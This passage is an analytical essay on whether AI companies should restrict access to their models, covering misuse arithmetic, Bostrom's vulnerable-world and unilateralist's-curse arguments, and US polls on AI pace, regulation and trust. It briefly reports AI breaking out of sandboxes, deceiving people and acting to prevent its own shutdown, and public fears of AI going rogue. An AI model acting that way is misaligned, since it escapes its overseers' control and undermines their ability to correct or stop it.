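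The lawyer example works because a trial has two sides and a judge, so one good lawyer can answer another, but victims of a new pathogen can't protect themselves by making another pathogen. Zuckerberg is less confident about biology. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, and he would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. However, the first such case could be a disastrous pandemic. Even in court, his plan would leave some inequality, since Meta intends to auction extra computing power and the richer side could buy more of it for its AI lawyer. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, adds that equal access to an AI agent does not give people equal power, because the companies that own the data centres still decide which models exist, how they behave and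 what they cost.

Meta would benefit from much of what Zuckerberg recommends. He says his company builds for individuals while most rivals build for institutions, and he asks for looser rules on training data and on *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs). He would also give the government privileged access to unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems, and perhaps a temporary advantage in using advanced ones, as long as the public did not have to wait much longer.

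The two men disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Howard argued in 2023 that lawmakers had time to wait and learn, citing a forecast that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Axios now writes about AI that breaks out of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run it, so outsiders may face some danger before a model is released. If superintelligence is close, waiting for harm before acting is riskier than it was when Howard proposed it.

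Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, software companies that use both their own models and models built by others. He warns of a "permissioned frontier" where scientists can do leading research only with the consent of a few firms that have come to see themselves as governors of the technology. He argues that the early internet could have gone the same way, because large telecommunications and computing companies had every incentive to close it. Researchers instead kept its basic protocols open, so anyone could build on them without asking. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded partly by governments and philanthropists, that would give leading scientists the models and computing power they need. This would extend access to excellent scientists outside the laboratories, but it would give the Minnesota truck driver nothing directly. Konwinski objects to a few experts having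 power over other experts, and his objection does not depend on what the companies think of ordinary people.

### Why a company might restrict a model

A company might limit access to AI to protect users from themselves, to protect other people from a few users, or to protect its own market. Only the first reason necessarily involves doubting users' judgement, and that doubt is sometimes reasonable. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI has launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and few adults would take a safer service for children as an insult. The charge of contempt for users is much stronger when a company keeps refusing a request that could hurt only the adult who made it, even after that adult has shown that they understand the danger.

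If the company mainly wants to protect strangers, its limits should cover abilities that could injure them. Its own staff should face checks too, and the limits should loosen once defences improve. They should also loosen if an equally capable model becomes freely available elsewhere, since withholding this one would then protect hardly anybody. A company guarding its market would tend to keep the limits even then, apply them most strictly to competitors, and relax them for anyone who paid enough. Anthropic's withdrawn policy on users who seemed to be training rival models fits a market motive best, although a company worried about safety might also want to stop others from copying its model's abilities.

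Anthropic's position on open-weight models is harder to interpret. In a post on Anthropic's website in July 2026, Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal", and would do little to prevent misuse because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Opposing a rule that would benefit his company commercially is some evidence against a market motive. However, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI had joined a letter supporting open models, which left Anthropic alone in defending the closed business model that all three rely on. Sam Altman of rival OpenAI has mocked Anthropic's warnings as "clearly incredible marketing", according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

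The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules. Amodei answers that California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The exemption addresses the concern about ten-person start-ups, but it does less for a challenger just above the threshold, which would have to follow the rules with far less money than Anthropic.

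A restriction can be justified even if the company imposing it has a bad motive, so suspecting a market motive is a poor reason to assume that the danger is imaginary. A locksmith who campaigns for stronger locks expects to sell more of them, but stronger locks may still be a good idea. A restriction that makes a company money could also prevent a massacre, and even a sincere one could merely keep a useful tool from people who need it. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take the company's word for the facts. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, point out that the laboratories know the most about what frontier models can do and would also gain from rules that limit competition. Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem, because the laboratory decides who gets access, what they may test and how much they may publish. A suspected market motive is therefore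 a good reason to demand independent evidence.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose one user in 10 million would use a certain model to cause a catastrophe. Among 100 million users, about ten would do so, and the chance that none would is less than 1 in 20,000. Among 1,000 vetted users, the chance that even one would is about 1 in 10,000. The rate is invented, but any small rate gives a similar contrast between large and small groups.

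This argument does not depend on a low opinion of the typical person. It assumes that 9,999,999 of every 10 million users are harmless, which is at least as generous as Howard's view of humanity. It also assumes that vetted users are as likely to be harmful as anyone else, although good vetting would make them less so. Restricted access is safer in this calculation only because so few people have it, so a thousand people chosen by lot would be just as safe.

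For the same reason, the argument cannot show that the thousand should be a company's employees and business partners. The company would need to add that these people will do more good with the model or are less likely to abuse it, and such claims can express the contempt that critics suspect. Kahn reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Although Sacks meant this as a criticism, a driving test is a fairly respectful restriction, because everyone takes it to guard against a dangerous few and almost anyone can pass. People outside a company's list of partners may have no comparable way to qualify for access.

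### Failed attempts, defenders, leaks and lost benefits

Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe may not be able to. Releasing a pathogen, for example, may also require a laboratory, materials, patience and luck. If ten of 100 million users want to cause a catastrophe and only one in 100 such people succeeds, they would cause 0.1 catastrophes on average, rather than ten if they all succeeded. People who would have succeeded without the model don't add to the risk of providing access, since withholding it would not stop them.

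Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would have used it for defence. Zuckerberg stresses that many minor computer systems will stay insecure unless the people who run them have good tools. If wide access let defenders stop 99 attacks out of 100, it would reduce the danger as much as making attacks 100 times harder. But Amodei rejects the claim that open-weight models necessarily favour defenders over attackers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Which side benefits more probably depends on the field. A programmer can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. Tiered access can give defenders a head start, but only if the company knows who they are.

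Leaks can matter more than vetting. If there is a 1% chance that the model escapes to all 100 million people, and every user willing to cause a catastrophe succeeds, the possibility of a leak adds 0.1 catastrophes on average, a thousand times as many as the 1,000 vetted users would cause. A company that screens its customers but doesn't secure the weights is guarding against the smaller risk. Howard thought that blackmail, bribery and theft made leaks nearly unavoidable, and if he is right, restricting access mostly delays the danger.

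The lost benefits of access matter most when the possible catastrophe is fairly small. If one user in 10 million is willing to cause a catastrophe and one in 100 of those succeeds, each additional user adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that is one expected death for every 100 users, which hardly any benefit could justify. If it would kill 1,000 people, that is one expected death for every million users, which better medical advice alone might outweigh. So the argument can support withholding help with pandemic pathogens without supporting limits on everything a criminal might find useful.

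### Abuse by the people who keep access

The most important omission, for critics of concentrated power, is that the insiders might abuse their position. A group with sole use of a very capable model could spy on opponents, manipulate elections or seize control of a government. Let *N* be the number of users under open access, *n* the number under restricted access, *p* the share who are willing to cause a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that a willing user succeeds. Let *a* be the extra probability of insider abuse that the restriction creates, and *h* the harm from that abuse compared with one catastrophe. Leaving leaks and lost benefits aside, the restriction reduces expected harm only if

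n·p·s + a·h < N·p·s.

If we keep the numbers above and assume that insider abuse is as bad as one catastrophe (*h* = 1), the result depends heavily on how often willing users succeed.

| Chance that a willing user succeeds | Average catastrophes with 100 million users | Extra chance of insider abuse that cancels the benefit of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10 | none is high enough |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | about 10% |
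| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |

Restriction is clearly better when success is certain, because insider abuse would have to be both certain and ten times as bad as a catastrophe to cancel the benefit. But if success is rare, even a small extra chance of tyranny would reverse the result. Someone might reasonably count permanent tyranny as ten catastrophes, which would divide every percentage in the table by ten.

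A developer has the full model and could abuse it even if it shared access, so only the added risk of abuse caused by restriction counts against restriction. Nobody has measured that added risk, how many users would be willing to misuse the model, or how often they would succeed, so supporters of openness and of restriction can each choose guesses that suit them. They could disagree completely about these numbers and still think equally well of the public.

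### A vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument about rare misuse in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are grey rather than black because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. If anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a tiny minority of people could have destroyed many cities.

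The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people have very different motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom does not measure the size of the residual, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, over ten times the rate in the calculation above.

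Bostrom's proposals include some access restrictions. For example, society could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. An AI laboratory does something similar when it sells a model's answers but keeps the weights. But Bostrom regards censoring dangerous knowledge as a stopgap at best, because other people will rediscover it. Restricting an AI model also gives society only a little time, which is wasted unless someone uses it to build defences.

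Bostrom also describes black balls that limits on public access would not protect against. In his "safe first strike" scenario, a technology gives powerful states a strong incentive to attack before their rivals do. The danger then comes from the states that would keep access. If advanced AI turns out to be such a technology, confining it to governments and their favoured contractors would leave the main threat in place.

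Bostrom's general solution to dangers that come from individuals is extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, so that officers could intervene as soon as software detected suspicious behaviour. He concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government strong enough to restrain every state would be a single point of failure. Requiring the tag would treat every citizen as a suspect, which is harsher than refusing them access to one AI model, though the requirement would at least apply to a laboratory's executives as well as its customers.

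Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum object to all this by appealing to the values Howard defends. Replying to one such critique, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter says that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. The commenter is right that the argument is conditional. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, and says that the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. But he also suggests that society might have to build the system before any such danger is visible, because there may be no time afterwards. People would then have to live with some risk of oppression to guard against a technology that might never exist.

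### Many developers, one mistake

People other than ordinary users can also make dangerous mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want the best for everyone, and any one of whom can take an action that affects them all. Each member estimates the value of the action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The action therefore happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it, even if everyone else is against it.

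If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the action's true value is −1, and each member's estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then mistakes the action for a good one about 16% of the time. With four members, at least one acts about half the time, and with ten, about 82% of the time. The risk grows with the size of the group even if no member is reckless, selfish or biased.

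Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because any developer can do it and it can't be undone. If ten companies have models of similar ability and nine decide that publication is too dangerous, the tenth company's decision determines whether such a model is published. This is a reason to restrict even well-meaning developers, and it doesn't depend on any judgement about the people who would download the model.

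Bostrom and colleagues propose that members of such a group become more reluctant to act alone. They could share their evidence, take a vote, or require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above 0, but each member of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also show that the curse works in reverse when any member can block an action. With the same errors, if a company, a regulator and an allied government each had a veto, at least one would block a release with a true value of +1 about 40% of the time. Adding gatekeepers therefore prevents more good releases as well as more harmful ones.

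An obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, such as a landowner's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest counting the views of outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers.

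Counting outsiders' views raises the question of who belongs in the group. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The four governments thought to know the secret would have voted against publication, but a vote among everyone whom nuclear war might kill could have gone either way. If the leading AI companies agreed to publish nothing dangerous, they would avoid the unilateralist's curse, but the agreement would have no better claim to input legitimacy than any other decision they made together. Bostrom and colleagues accept that there may be moral grounds for giving everyone affected a vote, but leave the question open.

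### Whether restrictions are what concentrates power

Access restrictions add less to the danger of concentrated power than their critics suppose if AI would concentrate power anyway, as Amodei argued on the social network X in August 2026 in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He called it a "false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers spend more resources on building them. He wrote that open weights help a little but mostly shift power towards whoever owns the most chips. Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing at the time (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*), so Amodei had a financial reason to play down the danger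 of companies like his own.

His critics supply some of the best evidence for his premise. In 2023 Howard estimated that training a leading model cost around $100 million, and hoped that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train rivals. Konwinski now puts the cost in the billions and admits that even a well-funded research commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. Openness is still useful even if the premise is true. A university that cannot afford to train a frontier model can inspect one whose weights are public, and a company that can choose among such models depends less on one supplier's prices and policies. Restrictions do add to the concentration of power, but less than they would if anyone could train a frontier model.

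Amodei also argued that fair institutions can disperse power. Courts protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does, he wrote, even if they may seem stuffy and elitist. He wants rules that constrain the leading companies most, such as tests that become stricter as a model approaches the frontier, and that leave room for smaller companies and open-weight models. Howard had predicted the opposite, that incumbents would capture a licensing board and make it perhaps the most powerful group in the world. Asawa and Gonzalez give a reason to take that prediction seriously. Nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for a company that makes them, so a regulator would have to rely on the firms it regulates. They propose independent public-interest institutions that have enough money and computing power to do frontier research and could train experts and advise governments.

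The comparison with courts supports public rules better than it supports Anthropic's decisions about who may use its models. A court hears both sides, gives reasons, follows published law and allows appeals, whereas a company can change its terms overnight, and a customer it cuts off may have nobody to appeal to. Governments can be just as abrupt. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that the export controls of June 2026 required a licence for any foreign national to use the restricted models, including those employed by Anthropic. The company responded by switching off one of the models for everyone.

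## Opinion polls on risk, pace, regulation and trust

Most Americans want stricter limits on AI, so it is hard to argue that a fearful elite is forcing limits on an unwilling public. But the main polls cover how fast companies should develop AI and how strictly the government should regulate it. They rarely cover whether a company may withhold a finished model from some customers, so they are much better evidence of public opinion on development restrictions than on access restrictions.

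Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked people six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, most recently in June 2026. Nearly all the growth in concern came within about eight months, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew changed the wording slightly after 2021, but concern was almost the same before and after the change, so the new wording probably does not explain the trend.

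The number of optimists depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American polls that recruited people at random. In Pew's, 37% took the middle answer and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a survey of 3,270 adults, run with Bentley University in May, in which 9% thought that AI does more good than harm, 39% thought the reverse and 52% saw equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March that offered no middle answer. In that poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives and 55% expected more harm. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in all five polls, but a company could accurately report that either a tenth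 or a third of the public is optimistic, depending on which poll it cited.

### How fast AI should develop

AP and NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right. Other pollsters got almost the same result with different methods. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% thought the pace was too fast and 16% were unsure. YouGov found 65% in a poll for *The Economist* at the end of May, and 71% on a similar question three weeks earlier. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in January about the use of AI rather than its development, and 6 in 10 thought it was moving too quickly.

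Quinnipiac asked a similar-sounding question, whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 51% said that it was. This measures surprise, which is compatible with wanting AI to slow down, speed up or carry on as before. Someone who had expected rapid progress and dreaded it would have answered "about as fast", and someone who was pleasantly surprised would have answered "faster".

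Thinking that AI is moving too fast also leaves open what to do about it. In the CBS News poll, which YouGov ran with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, Americans wanted a slowdown and a lead over China. These are compatible only if China slows down too or is already behind, and few Americans think it is behind. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 12% thought the United States was more advanced, 36% thought China was, and a third were not sure.

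An earlier Fox News poll, in December 2025, asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach, but the question had no option for people who wanted both to be careful and to stay ahead, as many probably did. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all.

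It is unclear how far Republicans and Democrats differ on slowing AI down. At the end of May, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in September, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast. President Trump had opposed a slowdown by then, which may have moved some Republicans, but the two polls used different samples and wording, so they cannot show that anybody changed their mind. Differences by age are also unclear. Younger people were more worried than older people in the AP-NORC poll, but voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to tell Fox News in January that AI was moving too fast.

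### What people want the government to do

The best evidence on regulation comes from a survey that asked mostly the same people one balanced question twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% of adults thought in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% thought so in June and July. In both waves, only 8% thought it had done too much. The rise from 65% to 68% could be chance, but over the same months opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, which is far too large a change to be chance.

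Quinnipiac found a larger majority for regulation at almost the same time as Annenberg's first wave, with 74% saying that the government was not doing enough. But Quinnipiac offered only two answers, that the government was doing enough or that it was not, so people who wanted less regulation could not say so. That may explain some of the nine-point difference. Some may also be because Quinnipiac polled by telephone and Annenberg polled online.

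The most lopsided result came from Fox News (2026), which found in May that 80% of voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. Almost nobody would say they oppose the public interest, and people who think innovation serves it had to choose between two goals they don't see as conflicting. The poll also found that 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. That result is more informative, although some of those voters could want looser rules.

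| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI's advance | 65% too quick, 22% about right, 1% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
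| Fox News | 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Speed of AI's use | about 60% too quick, about 30% right, 6% too slow |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government's record on regulating AI | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Government's record on regulating AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
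| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Public interest or innovation as the priority for regulation | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |

Slowing AI development looks much less popular when people choose from a list of remedies. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents could pick three measures that would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm came first (47%), followed by prioritising safety over growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%).

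Some of the other 73% may also have favoured slowing down but thought three other measures more useful. The list also split support for caution between two measures, since a company that puts safety ahead of growth would often have to slow down. Between 44% and 71% of people chose at least one of the two, depending on how many chose both. Still, the result suggests that many people who think AI is moving too fast would not make a slowdown their first demand. Liability, the most popular measure, lets companies build what they like and makes them pay for the damage, which is little use if the damage is more than any company could pay for.

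### How much weight the answers can bear

A slowdown gets much more support when people rate it by itself. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe.

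But people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, especially if they have not thought about it before. In the Bryson Gillette survey, regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software each won more support than the pause did. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have supported both, even though an American drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine and most software needs none. People may have been endorsing the idea of some regulation. Among the respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about AI, 39% supported even unrestricted development, although an immediate pause was that group's second most popular approach.

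Agreement bias has limits. YouGov showed people five statements adapted from well-known figures, without naming the figures, and majorities agreed with four. Two were Pope Leo XIV's, that AI does not know what love or friendship means and that people can embrace it to relieve suffering. The other two were a hopeful claim by the chief executive of Google and a reassuring one about jobs by the chief executive of OpenAI. But only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed, with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence.

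Many people have had little reason to form a firm view of AI. In Annenberg's summer wave, 24% had heard little or nothing about it. The researchers also compared each person's two answers, given four months apart, about AI's likely effect on the country. The correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second and 0 that it did not help predict it. The national totals hardly moved, even though many individuals gave a different answer the second time. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may have been choosing between answers that seemed about equally good.

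Being better informed about AI does not necessarily make people less worried about it. Half of those who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of people with high quiz scores thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. However, the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already believed AI was dangerous may have scored higher for that reason, which weakens the second comparison.

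How pollsters recruit people can matter even more than what they ask. Roser left out surveys of opt-in panels, which anybody can join, and cites a notorious one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked the same question of people it had recruited at random and found 3%. Anthropic drew its respondents from YouGov's online panel. Its reported margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only random sampling error, and interviewing 52,000 people does not correct for differences between those who join a panel and those who don't. This seems to matter little for opinions on the pace of AI, since YouGov's 65% is close to Pew's 63%. Nobody has made the same comparison for Anthropic's list of remedies.

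Much of the research also comes from organisations with an interest in the result. Zhang observes in *Public Opinion Toward AI* that companies, think tanks and governments have done more of it than academics have. A sponsor can influence the findings without falsifying anything, by choosing which proposals to test and what to tell respondents first. Bryson Gillette's description of superhuman AI was fairly balanced in mentioning both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but it also told respondents that the technology might improve itself within weeks. The results of Anthropic's survey are somewhat more credible where they reflect badly on the company.

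Combining many surveys reduces the influence of any one sponsor. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), brings together academic studies, commercial polls and research using other methods, such as media analysis. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a related database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Brookings reports that the database's creators found the American and British publics more concerned than optimistic, and that many people held mixed or even inconsistent views. The newest polls fit that finding well. But GovAI's review was not systematic, so it may omit studies that point the other way, and it focused on North America and Europe.

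### What people fear

Job loss was the most common fear in every state in Anthropic's survey. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Only three harms worried a majority: job loss (64%), becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%).

Other pollsters asked instead what people expect to happen to jobs. Fewer jobs were predicted by 79% of respondents in Gallup's survey and 71% in Pew's. In Quinnipiac's, the share was 70%, up from 56% a year earlier. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% predicted fewer jobs and 18% predicted more. People are calmer about their own prospects. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI making their jobs obsolete. In YouGov's, 41% expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely negative and 17% mostly or entirely positive,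 but people split almost evenly on whether AI would be good or bad for them personally.

How high a fear ranks in a poll depends on what else is on the list. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, and the most people expected harm to personal privacy (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Losing control of AI was not among the areas. Anthropic did include AI "going rogue" in its list, and fewer people worried about it than about criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. Every harm on that list worried at least a quarter of people, so the share who worried about rogue AI must have been between a quarter and a half.

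When pollsters ask about loss of control separately, far more people express concern. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Roser reports. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most people in the September CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. So the public seems to fear both misuse and loss of control, but misuse more. Anthropic also did its fieldwork nearly a year before the other polls, and worry about rogue AI may have grown since.

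The finding that 73% are concerned about survival is consistent with the finding that 22% think superintelligence would kill everyone, because the questions were about different things. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason both to be very concerned and to reject the claim that extinction is certain. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if the risk can be small, but knowing that people are somewhat concerned about a potential threat doesn't tell us how likely they think it is or how much they would give up to avoid it.

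Many people who think AI is moving too fast still do not want it to stop, partly because they would lose benefits they expect from it. In Annenberg's spring wave, 57% thought AI would benefit medical research, while only 16% thought AI would harm it. Nearly half of the people in Anthropic's survey put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI.

### Whom people trust to decide

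In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Trust was only slightly higher for state and local governments (19%), the federal government (20%) and international bodies (20%). Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%. This question comes close to measuring perceived legitimacy, but a person can doubt a government's judgement and still think it has the right to decide.

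Many people seem to take that view. In the same survey, 71% wanted the government to help develop and regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. Even if that 71% included everyone who trusted the federal government to decide, at least 51% of Americans must want the government involved without trusting it to decide. Fox News found in January that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei admite que la industria de la IA aún no cumple* reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and about 6 in 10 had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. So people trust the government slightly more than they trust the companies in Anthropic's survey and slightly less in Pew's, and neither difference is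 large enough to justify handing the decision to one of them.

People can reasonably want a government they distrust to supervise AI. Someone who trusts neither a builder nor the building inspector may still prefer an inspected house, because the two have different reasons to cheat. In the CBS poll, people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. In a May Fox News poll that let voters name more than one body, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility and 51% said the federal government should.

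Some of the disagreement in polls over who should regulate AI comes from the answer choices. When Fox News made voters choose one overseer in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Congress and the president are both federal, and together they had 35%, more than the industry or the states. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third were not sure. Americans are therefore less divided over which level of government should act than over which politicians they would trust to do it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party would handle it better.

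The public wants limits but distrusts nearly everyone in a position to set them. Fewer than one in six people trust a company to decide whether to restrict its own models, even though most may want the restrictions. Government intervention has broad support, but people have little confidence in how the government will carry it out.

The Bryson Gillette survey found that people's preferred bodies for deciding on advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Handing the decision to independent experts would bring the public closer to technocratic rule than most democrats would like. The survey also leaves out Dahl's problem of how to choose the experts, because respondents can picture whichever ones they like. A government would probably have to choose them and enforce their decisions.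 Fewer than half of the people in Anthropic's survey said they trusted even independent experts, and one in five in the Bryson Gillette survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

### Evidence from other countries

The Irish Times' *‘AI sucks!’* (2026) reports Stanford University research in which Americans had less faith in their leaders' ability to regulate AI than people in any of 29 other countries. The opinion piece suggests that people like AI more where the state tries to make sure they benefit from it. It points to Japan, which encourages companies to use AI alongside workers rather than to replace them, and to the Nordic countries, where workers often have a formal say in how employers introduce it. The explanation is plausible, but those countries differ from the United States in many other ways, such as how well they support people who lose their jobs.

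Distrust of AI is common in much of Europe too, according to *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI that discusses surveys by Pew and the publicity firm Edelman. But Edelman's averages across countries, reported in Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it’s AI’s biggest problem*, show that 62% trusted business in general, 58% charities and other non-governmental organisations, 52% government and 52% the media. These figures do not show how far people elsewhere trust AI companies in particular. They are still a reason not to assume that every country would rank its institutions as Americans do, or would want the same body to control AI.

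### Why people distrust AI companies

The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for helping to turn Americans against AI, and especially against data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Amodei replied on X on 15 August 2026 that the real cause was a crisis of trust. He wrote that ordinary people "don't trust companies, governments, or the tech industry" and that the causes go back decades, with AI only the latest example (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

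The main alternative explanation is that people have specific complaints about what AI is doing now. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* lists pollution from a data centre in Memphis, the use of copyrighted work to train models, layoffs, scams, and mental breakdowns among some heavy chatbot users. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, whose position is between the two. He thinks people distrust technology executives because of what social media did to them, so the distrust is older than AI but people had good reasons for it.

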